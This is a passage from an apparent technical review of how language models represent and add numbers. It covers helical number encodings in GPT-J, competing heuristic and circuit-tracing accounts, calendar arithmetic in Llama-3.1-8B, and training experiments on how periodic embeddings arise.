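| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full state and clearly outperforms the nine principal components. The principal components capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can, so the helix must capture variation that matters more for the sum. The polynomial has the same number of terms but achieves only 37%, so not every smooth curve through the numbers would do as well as the helix.

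Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix's nine functions were flexible enough to fit almost anything. They assigned the numbers to the states in random order and fitted the helix again, and the shuffled helix had no causal effect. They also fitted the real helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and it still outperformed the principal components. Removing the helix directions from the state harmed addition about as much as removing the entire state. The helical fits also did well in patching tests on Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

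The helix is less successful than the principal components on three of the six tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. For the division, the polynomial matches the helix. Solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating a, so the shortfall there suggests that GPT-J's states contain information about the number itself that the helix doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be more such structure, and they limit their claim that the helix is the relevant encoding to addition.

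### The linear term and the slow wave

The patching results are stronger evidence for the short periods than for a separate linear term. Removing the linear term lowers the effect on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83. Addition might hardly use this term, or the wave of period 100 might mostly compensate for its removal.

A linear component and a slow wave are hard to tell apart over the range from 0 to 99. A sine of period 100, which completes one turn over that range, accounts for 61% of the variance of a straight line, and a cosine of period 200, which completes half a turn, accounts for nearly 99%. A nearly linear principal component could therefore be part of a slow wave, as the theory of Karkada and colleagues would predict for an open-ended scale. Data from two-digit numbers alone can't distinguish the two, and the break at 100 makes it difficult to extend the range.

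Another reason period 100 has weaker support than the shorter periods is that the evidence doesn't establish its exact value. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people count in tens. However, a transform over 360 numbers has no component at exactly 100, and its nearest periods are 90 and 120. The patching tests compared only combinations of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Of these, 100 was the best single period for Pythia-6.9B, which shows that a slow wave is useful but not that its period has to be 100. The range is also 100 numbers long, so a wave that fits it exactly once would have this period in any number system.

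A linear encoding, even if it is real, would be too imprecise for addition on its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. Adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Over this range, the fit still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact sums. They suggest that the circles compensate for this imprecision.

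### Digits or waves

The same states may also fit a description in terms of digits. For the units digit, the circular probe of Levy and Geva and the helix agree, since both use a circle of period 10. For the tens digit, the probe's target angle is 108° for every number from 30 to 39, while the helix's angle increases steadily from 108° at 30 to 140.4° at 39. However, a probe can often recover the tens digit from a steadily increasing angle, and a regression on smooth waves can partly fit a step function, so the success of either method does not rule out the other description.

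Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to show that the slow wave is continuous. They fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the numbers that do onto it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. But they tested only whole numbers, not the points in between, and the weekday results show that a model may not use such points even when the known states form a neat circle.

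*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a method that could help decide whether models encode numbers as digits or waves, because it learns which functions of a concept are easiest to read from a model's states instead of assuming them in advance. In Llama 2-7b, it found several functions of the release dates of songs, films and books besides the date itself. Together these functions separated the decades, and the model represented some of them more precisely than the date. Modell demonstrated the method on dates and places, not on numbers. Its usual penalty on sharply bending functions would also need adjusting for numbers, because a wave of period 2 reverses at every step.

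## What interventions show about how pretrained models add

GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B both use periodic features to add. In GPT-J, a few middle layers turn the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. This is the central step of the Clock algorithm, although nobody has isolated the operation that multiplies the waves. Llama-3.1-8B uses different periods from those that the work on modular addition would suggest. It represents the months as a circle, yet it works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converting 14 to February.

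### The Clock circuit in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps. It first represents a and b as helices, each at its own position in the prompt. Attention heads then carry both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix of a + b at that token, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

The patching tests on the number tokens support the first step. To test the later steps, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the state at the last token. In some layers, patching in a nine-coordinate helix fitted to a + b did more to restore the right answer than patching in 27 principal components of the real state. The helix seems to capture the variation that matters for the sum, as at the number tokens.

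GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95%. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these components by what they output and where the output goes:

| Components | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 11 heads | 9–14, and one each in 16 and 18 | Carry the helices of a and b to the last token |
| 4 heads | 15–18 | Output the helices of a, b and a + b |
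| 4 MLPs | 14, 16, 17, 18 | Build the helix of a + b |
| 7 MLPs | 19–23, 26, 27 | Turn the helix of a + b into answer scores |
| 5 heads | 24–26, and one in 19 | Add the helix of a + b directly to the scores |

To check the roles of the heads, they replaced each head's output with only the helices that its role allows. The replacements kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs.

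The MLPs fall into two groups based on their direct and indirect effects. A component's direct effect reaches the answer scores without passing through later layers. MLPs 14 to 18 act mostly indirectly, through later layers, and their outputs fit the helix of a + b better with each layer. At layer 19 the fit worsens and the direct effect grows, as expected if the MLPs from there on convert the sum into an answer.

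### Neurons and errors in GPT-J

The circuit also holds up at the level of single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated the influence of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons and kept only the top 1%, fixing all the others at their average values. The model still got 80% of the prompts right. They then fitted each remaining neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum that enters its nonlinear function, with the formula

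N(a, b) = Σₜ cₜ · t + Σₜ Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T),

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T runs over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they ran the model with these fits in place of the real preactivations, it kept about 75% of its performance. Before layer 19, the terms in a and b dominate the fits. From layer 19 onwards, the terms in a + b dominate, and a neuron whose input has a certain period often raises and lowers the answer scores with the same period.

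These fits do not show how the model computes the sum. A preactivation is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, so it can add a wave of a to a wave of b but can't multiply them. A wave of a + b requires products such as cos(wa) · cos(wb), which only the nonlinear function can produce. We therefore know what enters MLPs 14 to 18 and what leaves them, but not what happens in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate this computation.

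This gap matters because the Pizza algorithm also starts from circles and ends with scores that peak at a + b. GPT-J follows the Clock in the broad sense that it builds a representation of the sum's angles. It is still unclear whether it also does so in the strict sense that separates the Clock from the Pizza. One could test this by checking whether the right answer's lead shrinks when a and b lie on opposite sides of a circle, as it does in a Pizza network.

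GPT-J's mistakes provide some evidence about the last step. Most of its wrong numerical answers have the right last digit but the wrong tens digit, with 45.7% being 10 too low and 27.9% being 10 too high. The low answers don't seem to come from a failure to carry, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant increase in them when the units digits add up to 10 or more. They found that the model's final scores for candidate answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so a + b − 10 and a + b + 10 also score highly. The scores tend to fall as the candidates get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common than high ones.

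### Heuristics and parallel paths

In a rival account, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that particular neurons carry out, rather than with an algorithm. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05. Nikankin and colleagues assign it two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6.

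This account is appealing because a correct answer does not require any component to represent the sum. For 36 + 59, some neurons might promote answers that end in 5 and others might promote answers between 90 and 99. Only 95 fits both. These rules don't have to be exact or cover every case, as long as enough of them promote the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results also give the account some support. The helix of a + b had a weaker effect at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activation patterns were unlike any they had seen in GPT-J. They think Llama probably adds with a modified algorithm, and they suspect that its different type of MLP is the reason.

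A third account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model. The paper describes two parallel paths for addition, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. A review of the paper gives an example of a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table: it becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

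The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers trace how these features affect one another on a given prompt, then test the result by suppressing or activating some of them in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists rather than as a complete description of the model.

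### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is only about the level of description. An example is a neuron in a late layer of GPT-J whose input is a wave in a + b with period 10 and which promotes answers with the matching last digit. It is correct to say that this neuron implements a rule about the result, as Nikankin and colleagues would, and also that it reads out one circle of the helix, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would.

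The two paths in Claude similarly correspond to parts of the helix. Waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, while the linear term and the wave of period 100 give the approximate size. The lookup table is also compatible with waves, because any table that depends only on the last digits of two numbers can be written in terms of waves that repeat every ten numbers. The tracing method may also favour tables. It describes a model through rarely active features, so a smooth wave might show up as many narrow rules. Testing this conjecture would require applying both methods to the same model.

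The accounts conflict over whether a model represents the sum before it outputs an answer, which the Clock requires but a bag of independent rules does not. In GPT-J, the effect of patching in the helix of a + b favours the Clock. Parallel paths fit either account, depending on whether they join before the output. GPT-J's errors don't distinguish between the accounts, because an answer that is off by exactly ten could come from a weak slow wave, a faulty approximate path or a missing rule about size.

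Studies also disagree somewhat about which components perform the addition. According to *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), Zhou and colleagues found that in GPT-2-XL, MLPs approximate the size of the answer and attention layers handle the modular part with fast waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, the MLPs do most of the computation at every period, while attention mainly moves information. Both findings could be right, because the models differ and Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on addition.

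### Calendar arithmetic in Llama

Questions about months and weekdays are a good test of whether language models add like the small networks, because the answers wrap around. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does not add six months to August by rotating the point for August half a turn, although the model has the circles that this algorithm would need.

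The model had to name the month that falls a given number of months after another, with offsets of up to two years. It also answered similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For offsets within one cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. For longer offsets, accuracy was around half.

The mistakes depend on whether the answer wraps around. The next table sorts the questions by the plain sum, counting January and Monday as 1 and taking hours as they stand:

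| Task | Sum within one cycle | Between one and two cycles | Between two and three cycles | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% | 71.4% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% | 70.8% |

If a model added months by rotating around a circle, four months after November should be as easy to compute as four months after January, because a circle has no beginning. But Llama evidently treats January as a starting point.

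The model is also bad at explicit modular arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues gave it 1,000 problems of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", and its accuracy was low for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. It still did worse than on the calendar questions when they limited the sums to the range those questions use. This extends an earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that models which can count weekdays fail when the same problems are written as arithmetic modulo 7.

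### Where the two inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month and the offset. This method trains small sets of directions in the model's state so that each set controls a single quantity. Each set has at most 8 directions for months and weekdays, and at most 16 for hours and ordinary addition. If the set for the starting month is right, copying the state's component along those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

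Just before the MLP of layer 18, such swaps at the last token worked in 93% to 99% of test cases for both the starting point and the offset in all three calendar tasks. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer now worked in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. Ordinary addition showed the same change at the same place, but swaps of a single input worked in only 62% to 64% of cases before the MLP. Swaps of the answer worked in 97% of cases after it.

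A shared location suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one. The search also selects directions by their effect on the answer, so success within a single task is less impressive. Swaps between tasks are a harder test because Feucht and colleagues trained the directions for each task separately.

### Swapping sums and months

Feucht and colleagues first copied the answer component from an addition prompt into a calendar prompt. If the model treats months as numbers, copying the component from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, this worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the unmodified model's accuracy on sums of the same size.

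The reverse swap shows the intermediate sum most directly. Copying the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt made the model output 14. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and the swap never made it more likely to name a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit, so the copied state doesn't specify one.

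Two further results count strongly against a circle with period 12. Questions with the sums 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but the swap turned them into different numbers. On such a circle, the two sums would be the same point. Also, when the model answered a question about months wrongly, the swap still produced the right sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", the state contained 30 even though the model failed to convert it to June.

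Many of the mistakes therefore seem to happen in the conversion from sum to month. This is also the least understood step, and Feucht and colleagues leave it for future work. Since the model can turn 14 into February but usually gets 14 modulo 12 wrong, the conversion is probably not a general remainder operation. It could be closer to a learned association between numbers and names, which would be weakest for large sums that rarely occur in text.

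For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues could predict the results of the swaps only by assuming that Monday counts as 5 instead of 1. They suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering, and they do not claim to understand the one Llama uses.

### The circle in the answer comes late

Engels and colleagues had shown that moving a weekday's point on the circle changes the model's answer. This finding still holds under the new account, because the circle at the weekday's own token identifies the day that enters the calculation. Moving the point therefore changes the sum, however the model adds.

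If the model added by rotating along the circle, the answer should also lie on a circle where the inputs combine. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to look for one. They found the circle at the token for the starting concept across the layers, but at the last token they could not reliably recover a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become available.

The late circle still affects which day the model outputs after the addition is over. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted closed curves through the average states for weekdays and months in layer 28 of the same model. When they moved a state along the weekday curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, but when they moved it in a straight line across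 the middle, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

### Steering with base-10 waves

To find out how Llama represents the intermediate sum, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary addition prompts. For each period from 1 to 150, they trained one probe to predict the cosine of a + b and another to predict the sine. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. Longer periods gave a strong but more diffuse signal, and the team chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit a base-10 system. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, they again found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although the natural periods of these tasks are 12, 7 and 24.

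The team then used the probes to steer the model. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so moving the state to the angles for 6 on every circle should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, the answers followed the chosen targets in all four tasks, even though the probes' training data included no calendar questions.

However, the intervention only worked this well with a scaling factor of 10, which meant moving each point to the right angle and also placing it ten times as far from the centre as it had been. Even then, results varied between prompts. The intervention worked for most targets with "Seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Such a large change may put the model into states that it never reaches on its own. The experiment therefore shows that these directions can control the answer, but not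 that they carry all the information about the sum. The swaps between tasks used components of normal size and are better evidence of what the model ordinarily does.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has 14,336 neurons. Feucht and colleagues projected each neuron's output weights onto the directions that control the answer, and selected the neurons whose projection was more than 0.4 times as long as the full vector of output weights. This gave 28 neurons for ordinary addition. The neurons they found in the same way for months and weekdays all belong to this set, as do all but one of those for hours. The table shows accuracy after interventions on the 28 neurons, with calendar offsets limited to one cycle:

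| Task | Unmodified | Only these neurons active in the layer 18 MLP | These neurons set to zero | Their signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |

These neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. The attention heads and the MLPs in all other layers stayed active throughout, so these neurons are not the whole circuit. Without them, the model still got 24% of additions right, so it must have another source of information about the sum. When only these 28 neurons were active in this MLP, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

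The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity repeats with its group's period as the sum grows, and its output points into the plane where the probes found the circle of that period. Within a group, the outputs add as vectors, and the direction of the total gives the sum's position on the circle. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the total should point at 144° for period 5, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20. The measured totals pointed in roughly these directions. Reversing the neurons' signs turns every total by 180°, which explains why it does more damage than removing the neurons.

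This result makes the Clock and the bag of heuristics easier to reconcile. The group with period 2 has only two neurons, one that becomes active when an even and an odd number are added and another that does so only when both numbers are even. Either could be called a heuristic. Without them, the model gives more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, which have the wrong parity. But the neurons also contribute to a shared representation of the sum, which the model can use to answer with a number or with a month. Rules that each led straight to particular answers would not explain why the sum can be moved from one task to the other.

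Feucht and colleagues studied a single model, and other models may not treat parity the same way. Bolton and colleagues examined wrong answers to multiplication problems, without intervening in the models. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer for that digit still had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, the rate was no higher than chance.

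### Multiplication in two kinds of neuron

The small networks in the margin proof combine their inputs by squaring a sum, which produces the product 2u(a)v(b). Llama's neurons can multiply more directly because its MLPs are gated. A gated neuron takes two different weighted sums of the state h and multiplies them:

activity = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h).

The vector g contains the neuron's gate weights, and u contains its second set of input weights. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones.

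In the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number mainly through the gate and the other mainly through the second set of weights. For example, the gate of one neuron with period 5 opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, while its second set of weights responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that this arrangement lets the model combine the two numbers by multiplying the two signals.

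Such a neuron and a squared neuron both multiply a function of a by a function of b. This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, and Feucht and colleagues do not make it. The algebra is close, though. Since SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, two gated neurons can produce an exact product:

SiLU(x) · y + SiLU(−x) · (−y) = xy.

Morwani and colleagues' construction also used two neurons per product, with squares instead of gates. When x and y are cosines and sines of a and b, either kind of network can compute the identities used by the Clock.

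Llama's actual neurons are messier than this construction. In ordinary addition, all 28 receive both numbers through both sets of weights, so their activity also contains terms that depend on a alone or on b alone, as in a squared neuron. The neuron for even sums barely uses its second input, which stays mostly negative whatever the numbers are. Its gate adds the parity signals of the two numbers and opens only when both are even. The neuron therefore combines the two numbers through the curve of SiLU, much as a ReLU neuron in a small network would, and makes little use of the multiplication that gating allows.

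## Training experiments that vary data, tokens and number base

Training runs that change one condition at a time show that periodic number embeddings have more than one cause. The uneven frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but not to make a number's last digit readable from its embedding. The last digit can become readable through the contexts in which numbers occur, or through training on addition problems whose answers span several tokens. Most of this evidence comes from one group working at one model size.

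### Addition with and without pretrained embeddings

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". Each number and answer was a single token. After fine-tuning on 27,400 sums, the pretrained model got 99.74% of the test sums right. The same architecture trained from random weights got 94.44% right, although it was trained for 500 passes through the training sums instead of 50.

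The pretrained network relies on fast waves to add. When Zhou and colleagues removed all waves with periods up to about 10 from the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, accuracy fell to 27%. The network trained from scratch has no prominent fast waves in its embeddings or in what its layers contribute to the answer scores. Its answers are never off by more than 2, so it apparently estimates the size of the sum and sometimes misses slightly. Adding numbers in this range therefore doesn't require fast waves, but the network that has them makes far fewer mistakes.

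The team tested the role of the embeddings using the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Trained from random weights, it got 53.95% of the test sums right. When the team copied the token embeddings from the pretrained model, froze them and started all other weights at random, it got 100% right with each of five random seeds.

This shows that something in the pretrained embeddings helps, but the embeddings contain everything the model learned about numbers from text, including their approximate size. Filtering the waves out of the embeddings before inserting them would be a stricter test. *FoNE* instead builds embeddings by hand from waves alone, with two coordinates for each digit. Zhou and colleagues report that a model with these embeddings needs 64 times less data to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit addition than one with ordinary embeddings. But *FoNE* also puts every number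 into a single token, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable digit

A Fourier spike is a peak at one period in the spectrum of number embeddings. Residue separability means that a linear classifier can read n mod T from the embedding of n. Fu and colleagues call the appearance of spikes across models "spectral convergence" and the appearance of residue separability "geometric convergence". They prove that an embedding can have Fourier spikes without residue separability.

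Sort the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into T classes by their remainder, where T divides N. Let μᵣ be the average embedding in class r and μ the average of all embeddings. The proof uses three quantities:

S_B = (1/T) · Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ
S_W = (1/N) · Σᵣ Σₙ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, with n running over class r
Φ_T = Σ |F(ℓ/T)|², for ℓ = 1, …, T − 1

S_B describes how far apart the class averages are, and S_W how much the embeddings vary within a class. Φ_T is the total power of all the waves that repeat every T numbers. Averaging over a class cancels every other wave, so the class averages contain exactly the waves that Φ_T counts. This gives

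Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N,

where the trace Tr(S_B) is the average squared distance of the class averages from μ. (The main text of the paper once prints this relation the wrong way round, but the proof has it in this form.)

If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide. A logistic regression probe, the kind Fu and colleagues use, then does no better than chance, because its training loss is lowest when its weights on the embeddings are zero. Their conclusion that no linear probe can do better than chance is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

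A large Φ_T, on the other hand, promises little. Take the numbers from 0 to 99, and let r be the last digit of n and m its tens digit. Give each number an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = r + B · m.

Each last-digit class contains every tens digit once, so changing B moves all ten class averages by the same amount. They stay one unit apart, S_B is (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25, and Φ₁₀ is 100 · 8.25 = 825 whatever B is. The classes themselves change completely:

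| | B = 0.01 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₁₀ | 825 | 825 |
| Embeddings of 7, 37 and 97 | 7.00, 7.03, 7.09 | 7, 10, 16 |
| Variance within a class | 0.000825 | 8.25 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 19% |

With B = 1, the numbers 37, 46 and 55 all have the embedding 10, so no classifier can tell their last digits apart. This is not visible in the spectrum, where the power at period 10 is still about 80 times that at the neighbouring frequencies. With a large enough B, the best possible accuracy is 1/T + (T − 1)/N, which approaches chance as the range grows.

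The counterexample requires both digits to share one coordinate. If each digit had its own direction, a probe could exclude the tens digit. The web summary by Fu and colleagues places the two terms on independent axes, where the counterexample would fail.

Real embeddings have many coordinates, 1,024 for 1,000 numbers in the main experiments. A linear classifier with that many coordinates can fit almost any labelling of its training numbers, so only its accuracy on held-out numbers is informative. What helps there is a direction in which the classes differ a lot and the numbers within each class differ little. Fu and colleagues measure the best available ratio of these two variances, which is the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B, and they show that

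Φ_T / (N · (T − 1) · λ_max(S_W)) ≤ best ratio ≤ Φ_T / (N · λ_min(S_W)),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. When the variation within classes is much larger in some directions than in others, the two limits are far apart, and the same spectrum is compatible with a good probe or a useless one.

### What the text has to contain

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 320 million parameters on about ten billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has one token for each number from 0 to 999. They scored their probes on held-out numbers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect score:

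κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

They then repeated the training while withholding particular kinds of information. In some runs, they limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the network could process together. In another, they kept the words of every text but replaced its numbers with a sequence of consecutive numbers from other documents. In the most drastic run, they replaced every number with an independent random draw, preserving only how often each number occurs.

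| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only 1 number visible | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | Chance |

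The spectrum hardly changed. Every condition, including the last, produced spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

The resampled text shows how little a network has to learn to produce the spikes. To predict such text well, it only needs to learn how common each number is, which it could store along a single direction in its embeddings. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so that direction would have a periodic component. But numbers with the same last digit, such as 7 and 937, can differ greatly in how common they are, so the ten classes would overlap along it, as they do in the example with B = 1. The raw frequencies show the same overlap. Their spectrum has the same spikes, but the probes scored at chance when Fu and colleagues used them as embeddings.

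How well the last digit can be read depends on the context in which numbers appear. Swapping numbers between texts keeps their order but separates them from the surrounding words, which removes about two thirds of the score. When the transformer never saw two numbers together, it could rely only on the surrounding words, and it still scored 45.0. Word2vec scored 29.3 on the same text, so the transformer gets more information from the words near a number than word2vec does. It is still unknown which words carry that information.

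Having several numbers appear together also helps, as does a longer context. These contributions overlap because a longer context usually contains more numbers, so the table doesn't show how much of the score each one accounts for separately.

On unmodified text, the probe reached 96.1 for parity, 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5 and 34.9 for modulo 4, and it stayed near chance for modulo 3, 7 and 9. The remainder modulo 5 is harder to read than the last digit, even though the last digit determines it, because a linear probe can't first identify the digit and then group 2 with 7. It can group them only if they are already close along some directions, and on the circle of period 10 they are on opposite sides.

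Public pretrained models score much higher. In eight of them, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Some also encode remainders that a number's last digit does not determine, so they must have learned these from something else. Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 modulo 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.8 modulo 3, 84.4 modulo 7 and 92.0 modulo 9.

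During pretraining on text, spikes and probe scores both grew smoothly, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. The team also fine-tuned two finished networks on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The network trained on unmodified text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. Residue separability may explain the difference, but resampling also destroys any information in the text about the size of numbers, and that information should help with addition too.

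### Architecture and optimizer

The type of network and the training method also affect the probe scores when the text is unchanged. Fu and colleagues trained transformers, an LSTM, and two more recent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The last three carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. They also compared AdamW, a standard optimizer, with Muon, a newer one for the weight matrices of hidden layers.

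| Network | κ for the last digit with Muon | κ for the last digit with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not trained | Near chance |

The LSTM shows the theorem in practice. Its Φ₁₀ was larger than the transformer's, but its best ratio of variances was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies, which suggests that its embeddings contained little information about numbers beyond those frequencies.

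Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, but adding residual connections like those in a transformer raised the last-digit score to 39 and the parity score to 85. The variation within classes also became more even, with λ_max/λ_min falling from 8,569 to 1,048. So reading text one token at a time, which Mamba-2 also does, doesn't explain why the plain LSTM failed.

The effect of the optimizer is harder to interpret. In the Muon runs, AdamW still trained the embeddings, so any change in them must have come indirectly, through the hidden layers. The learning rate for the hidden weights was also ten times higher with Muon, so the difference in the table may not be due to the update rules themselves.

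### Addition with answers in one token or several

Fu and colleagues then trained the same transformer from random weights on sums alone. They ran each experiment with both optimizers and two random seeds.

One experiment used numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. The networks' accuracy rose smoothly until it was nearly perfect. Regardless of the optimizer, their embeddings had sharp spikes, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

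The other experiment used every pair of numbers whose sum is at most 999, so each number and each answer fit into one token. The spectrum varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probe scores stayed near chance. One AdamW run memorized the training sums and then suddenly generalized, while the other never learned them. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks, but at frequencies unrelated to the decimal system.

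Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what each output token requires. Take 417,608 + 251,730 = 669,338. The last token of the answer comes from 608 + 730 = 1,338, of which the network has to write 338 and carry 1. If the digits are in groups of three from the right, every output token is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where the carry γᵢ is 0 or 1. Ordinary addition thus turns into modular addition as soon as numbers occupy several tokens. In the single-token experiment no sum ever wraps around, and the same examples would be equally correct as arithmetic modulo 1,111.

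This also narrows Zhou and colleagues' earlier conclusion that networks acquire fast waves from pretraining. The network they trained from scratch had seen only sums with single-token answers. Training on addition can produce the waves without any text, provided the answers span several tokens.

The experiments differ in more than whether the sums wrap around. There are only about 500,000 single-token sums, and training repeated each one roughly a thousand times, which encourages memorization. Fu and colleagues also trained on six-digit sums with two tokenizers, and found the spikes and readable remainders only with three-digit tokens. But the other tokenizer needs a token for nearly every number up to a million, which makes the task harder. A cleaner test would keep the single tokens and the number of examples fixed, and change only whether the sums wrap around at 1,000.

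### What tied embeddings explain

The requirement to add modulo 1,000 concerns the output, while the waves appear in the embeddings of the input. The link is that these networks have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same vectors to read tokens and to score them. If h is the network's final internal state, the score of candidate c is

score(c) = ⟨h, e(c)⟩.

When a sum increases by one, the highest score has to move to the next candidate, and from 999 it has to return to 0. Waves that repeat every 1,000 numbers can do this. Since the scores are computed from e(c), the embeddings have to contain these waves. With separate output vectors, the waves could be in those vectors and not in the input embeddings.

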